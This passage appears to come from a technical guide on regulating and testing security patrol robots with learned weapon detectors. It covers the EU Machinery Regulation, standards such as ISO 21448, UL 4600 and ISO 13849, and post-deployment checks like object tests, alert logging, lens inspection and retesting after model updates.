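Robots usually count as machinery, and the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 15. Until those apply, an approver who wants Article 15's protections for a robot classed only as machinery has to write them into the contract.

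The new requirements will cover high-risk AI that serves as a safety component or is itself the machinery. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A detector that stops the robot when a person is in front of it fits this definition. A weapon detector that only alerts guards is harder to classify, because its maker could describe it as a convenience for security staff, although a false alert can put someone in danger.

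The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of the control system not lead to a hazardous situation, and that protective devices stay fully effective or give a stop command. Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply the special equipment the tests need. According to a summary by CEMA, the European farm-machinery association, autonomous mobile machines must also stay within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection.

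Under the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machinery that contains such systems. Neither the main list of definitions nor the shorter one in the annex on safety requirements includes "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a detector that its maker trained once and froze before sale.

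The regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, so it could cover a patrol robot built for a private security firm but not one built for the police. It defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A false report of a weapon fits that definition poorly if the harm comes from how armed officers respond.

### Technical standards

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its specification or performance is inadequate, for instance when glare degrades the images from a working camera. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic faults, such as a broken image chip. A scratched lens on a camera with working electronics might not clearly fall under either, so whoever writes the safety argument should state where it deals with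 each fault on the list.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), a specification for AI in road vehicles, covers both inadequate outputs and random hardware errors in AI components. Both documents apply to series-production road vehicles, so a patrol robot is outside their scope, though its builder can borrow their methods. ISO marked the first for revision in October 2025 and the second in February 2026, so an approver should check which edition a supplier means.

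UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, is closer to a mobile robot's needs. UL, a US standards organisation, wrote it for vehicles that operate without human supervision, but also has mining, farming, maintenance and light drones in mind. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. According to GlobalSpec, its scope includes physical attacks that damage sensors. GlobalSpec also quotes the standard's description of its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

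UL 4600 covers maintenance, inspection and safety performance indicators, as The Robot Report notes, but gives no guidance on human supervision. A robot whose alerts go to a reviewer therefore needs separate evidence for the human review. UL states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable risk level. A certificate of conformity may show that the supplier considered damaged lenses, but the approver still has to ask for the error rate.

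Robot-safety standards such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for personal care robots mainly concern injuries the robot can cause, such as crushing. Builders often design protective stops to ISO 13849, whose performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Under the 3/N rule, showing this by testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 342 years for one robot running continuously. This is a strong reason to base the protective stop on a simpler sensor, such as a certified laser scanner, rather than on a learned detector alone.

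### Checks after deployment

A robot that passed its tests can get worse in service, so the operator should regularly show it known objects, such as a phone, a drill and an imitation gun. Suppose the detector normally finds 95% of them, the operator shows it ten a week in varied positions, and the robot gets a repair check whenever the detector finds seven or fewer. An undamaged robot will then trigger a check about once every 87 weeks. If dirt lowers the detection rate to 70%, each weekly test has a 62% chance of triggering a check, and there is an 85% chance that at least one of two tests will.

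Testing ten objects a week can reveal a large drop in detection, but not a rise in false gun reports from one phone in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The people who receive alerts must also know about the imitation gun beforehand, or the test could lead to a police response. The Machinery Regulation supports such checks by requiring that users be able to test safety functions, but this doesn't show that the checks catch lens damage. An operator can find out whether they do by repeating the weekly test with damaged covers.

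The operator should also log every alert that the robot suppresses or a reviewer cancels. If a fleet makes 41 false weapon reports a week and its monitor suppresses 40, the guards receive only one and may think the detector is excellent until a software change disables the monitor. Each log entry should include the image, both scores, the software version and when each recipient saw the alert or its cancellation.

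The evidence for logging comes from incidents rather than experiments. The Kenwood timeline showed that reviewers had cancelled the alert about 11 minutes before the principal reported it, while gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden crashes from investigators. The European Union's machinery rules require control systems to keep records of safety-software versions for five years and, for self-evolving systems, data on safety decisions for one year. Both are kept only to prove conformity to an authority on request, so a buyer who wants the logs for other purposes should secure access in the contract.

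Operators can also use logs to detect a change in the error rate. Twenty robots working eight hours a day accumulate 1,120 hours a week. At a rate of one false weapon report per 1,000 hours, three or more reports would occur by chance in about 10% of weeks, but five or more in only 0.6%, so five in one week are reason enough to inspect the fleet.

Lens inspection needs little equipment. A worker can look at the lens under a lamp, clean it and photograph any damage. The robot can film the same printed card each time it charges, and comparing these pictures over months may reveal a haze that develops too slowly to notice otherwise. A broken lens was among the worst faults in the simulated driving tests, which is a good reason to look for cracks. The tests do not show how many cracks a worker would find, so an operator should include some damaged covers in an inspection trial.

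Retesting after a model update has the strongest experimental support, although the experiments used undamaged cameras. Pathak and colleagues found that retraining a detector on road scenes made it almost useless on everyday objects, and Jaeger and colleagues found that changing only the number format weakened a monitor. Even an update that leaves the detector's training unchanged can therefore affect safety.

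The law may not require such a retest. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a danger, and it requires new protective measures. A planned model update could fall outside this definition, so the operator needs its own rule for when to retest.

Old footage is useful here because the aim is to compare two versions, not to estimate an hourly rate. The operator runs both versions on the same clean and damaged recordings and examines every weapon report that only one version produces. NHTSA asked Tesla for similar comparisons across versions, and for its definition of "regressions", a measure in Tesla's internal documents. The word usually means things that worked before an update and fail after it. If the new version behaves differently, the count of hours without a false report has to restart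 from zero.

After replacing a damaged camera, the operator should check focus and alignment, repeat the test with known objects, and recalibrate the monitor's threshold on clean images from the new camera. A threshold chosen for the old camera might flag every frame from the new one, or miss the next crack.
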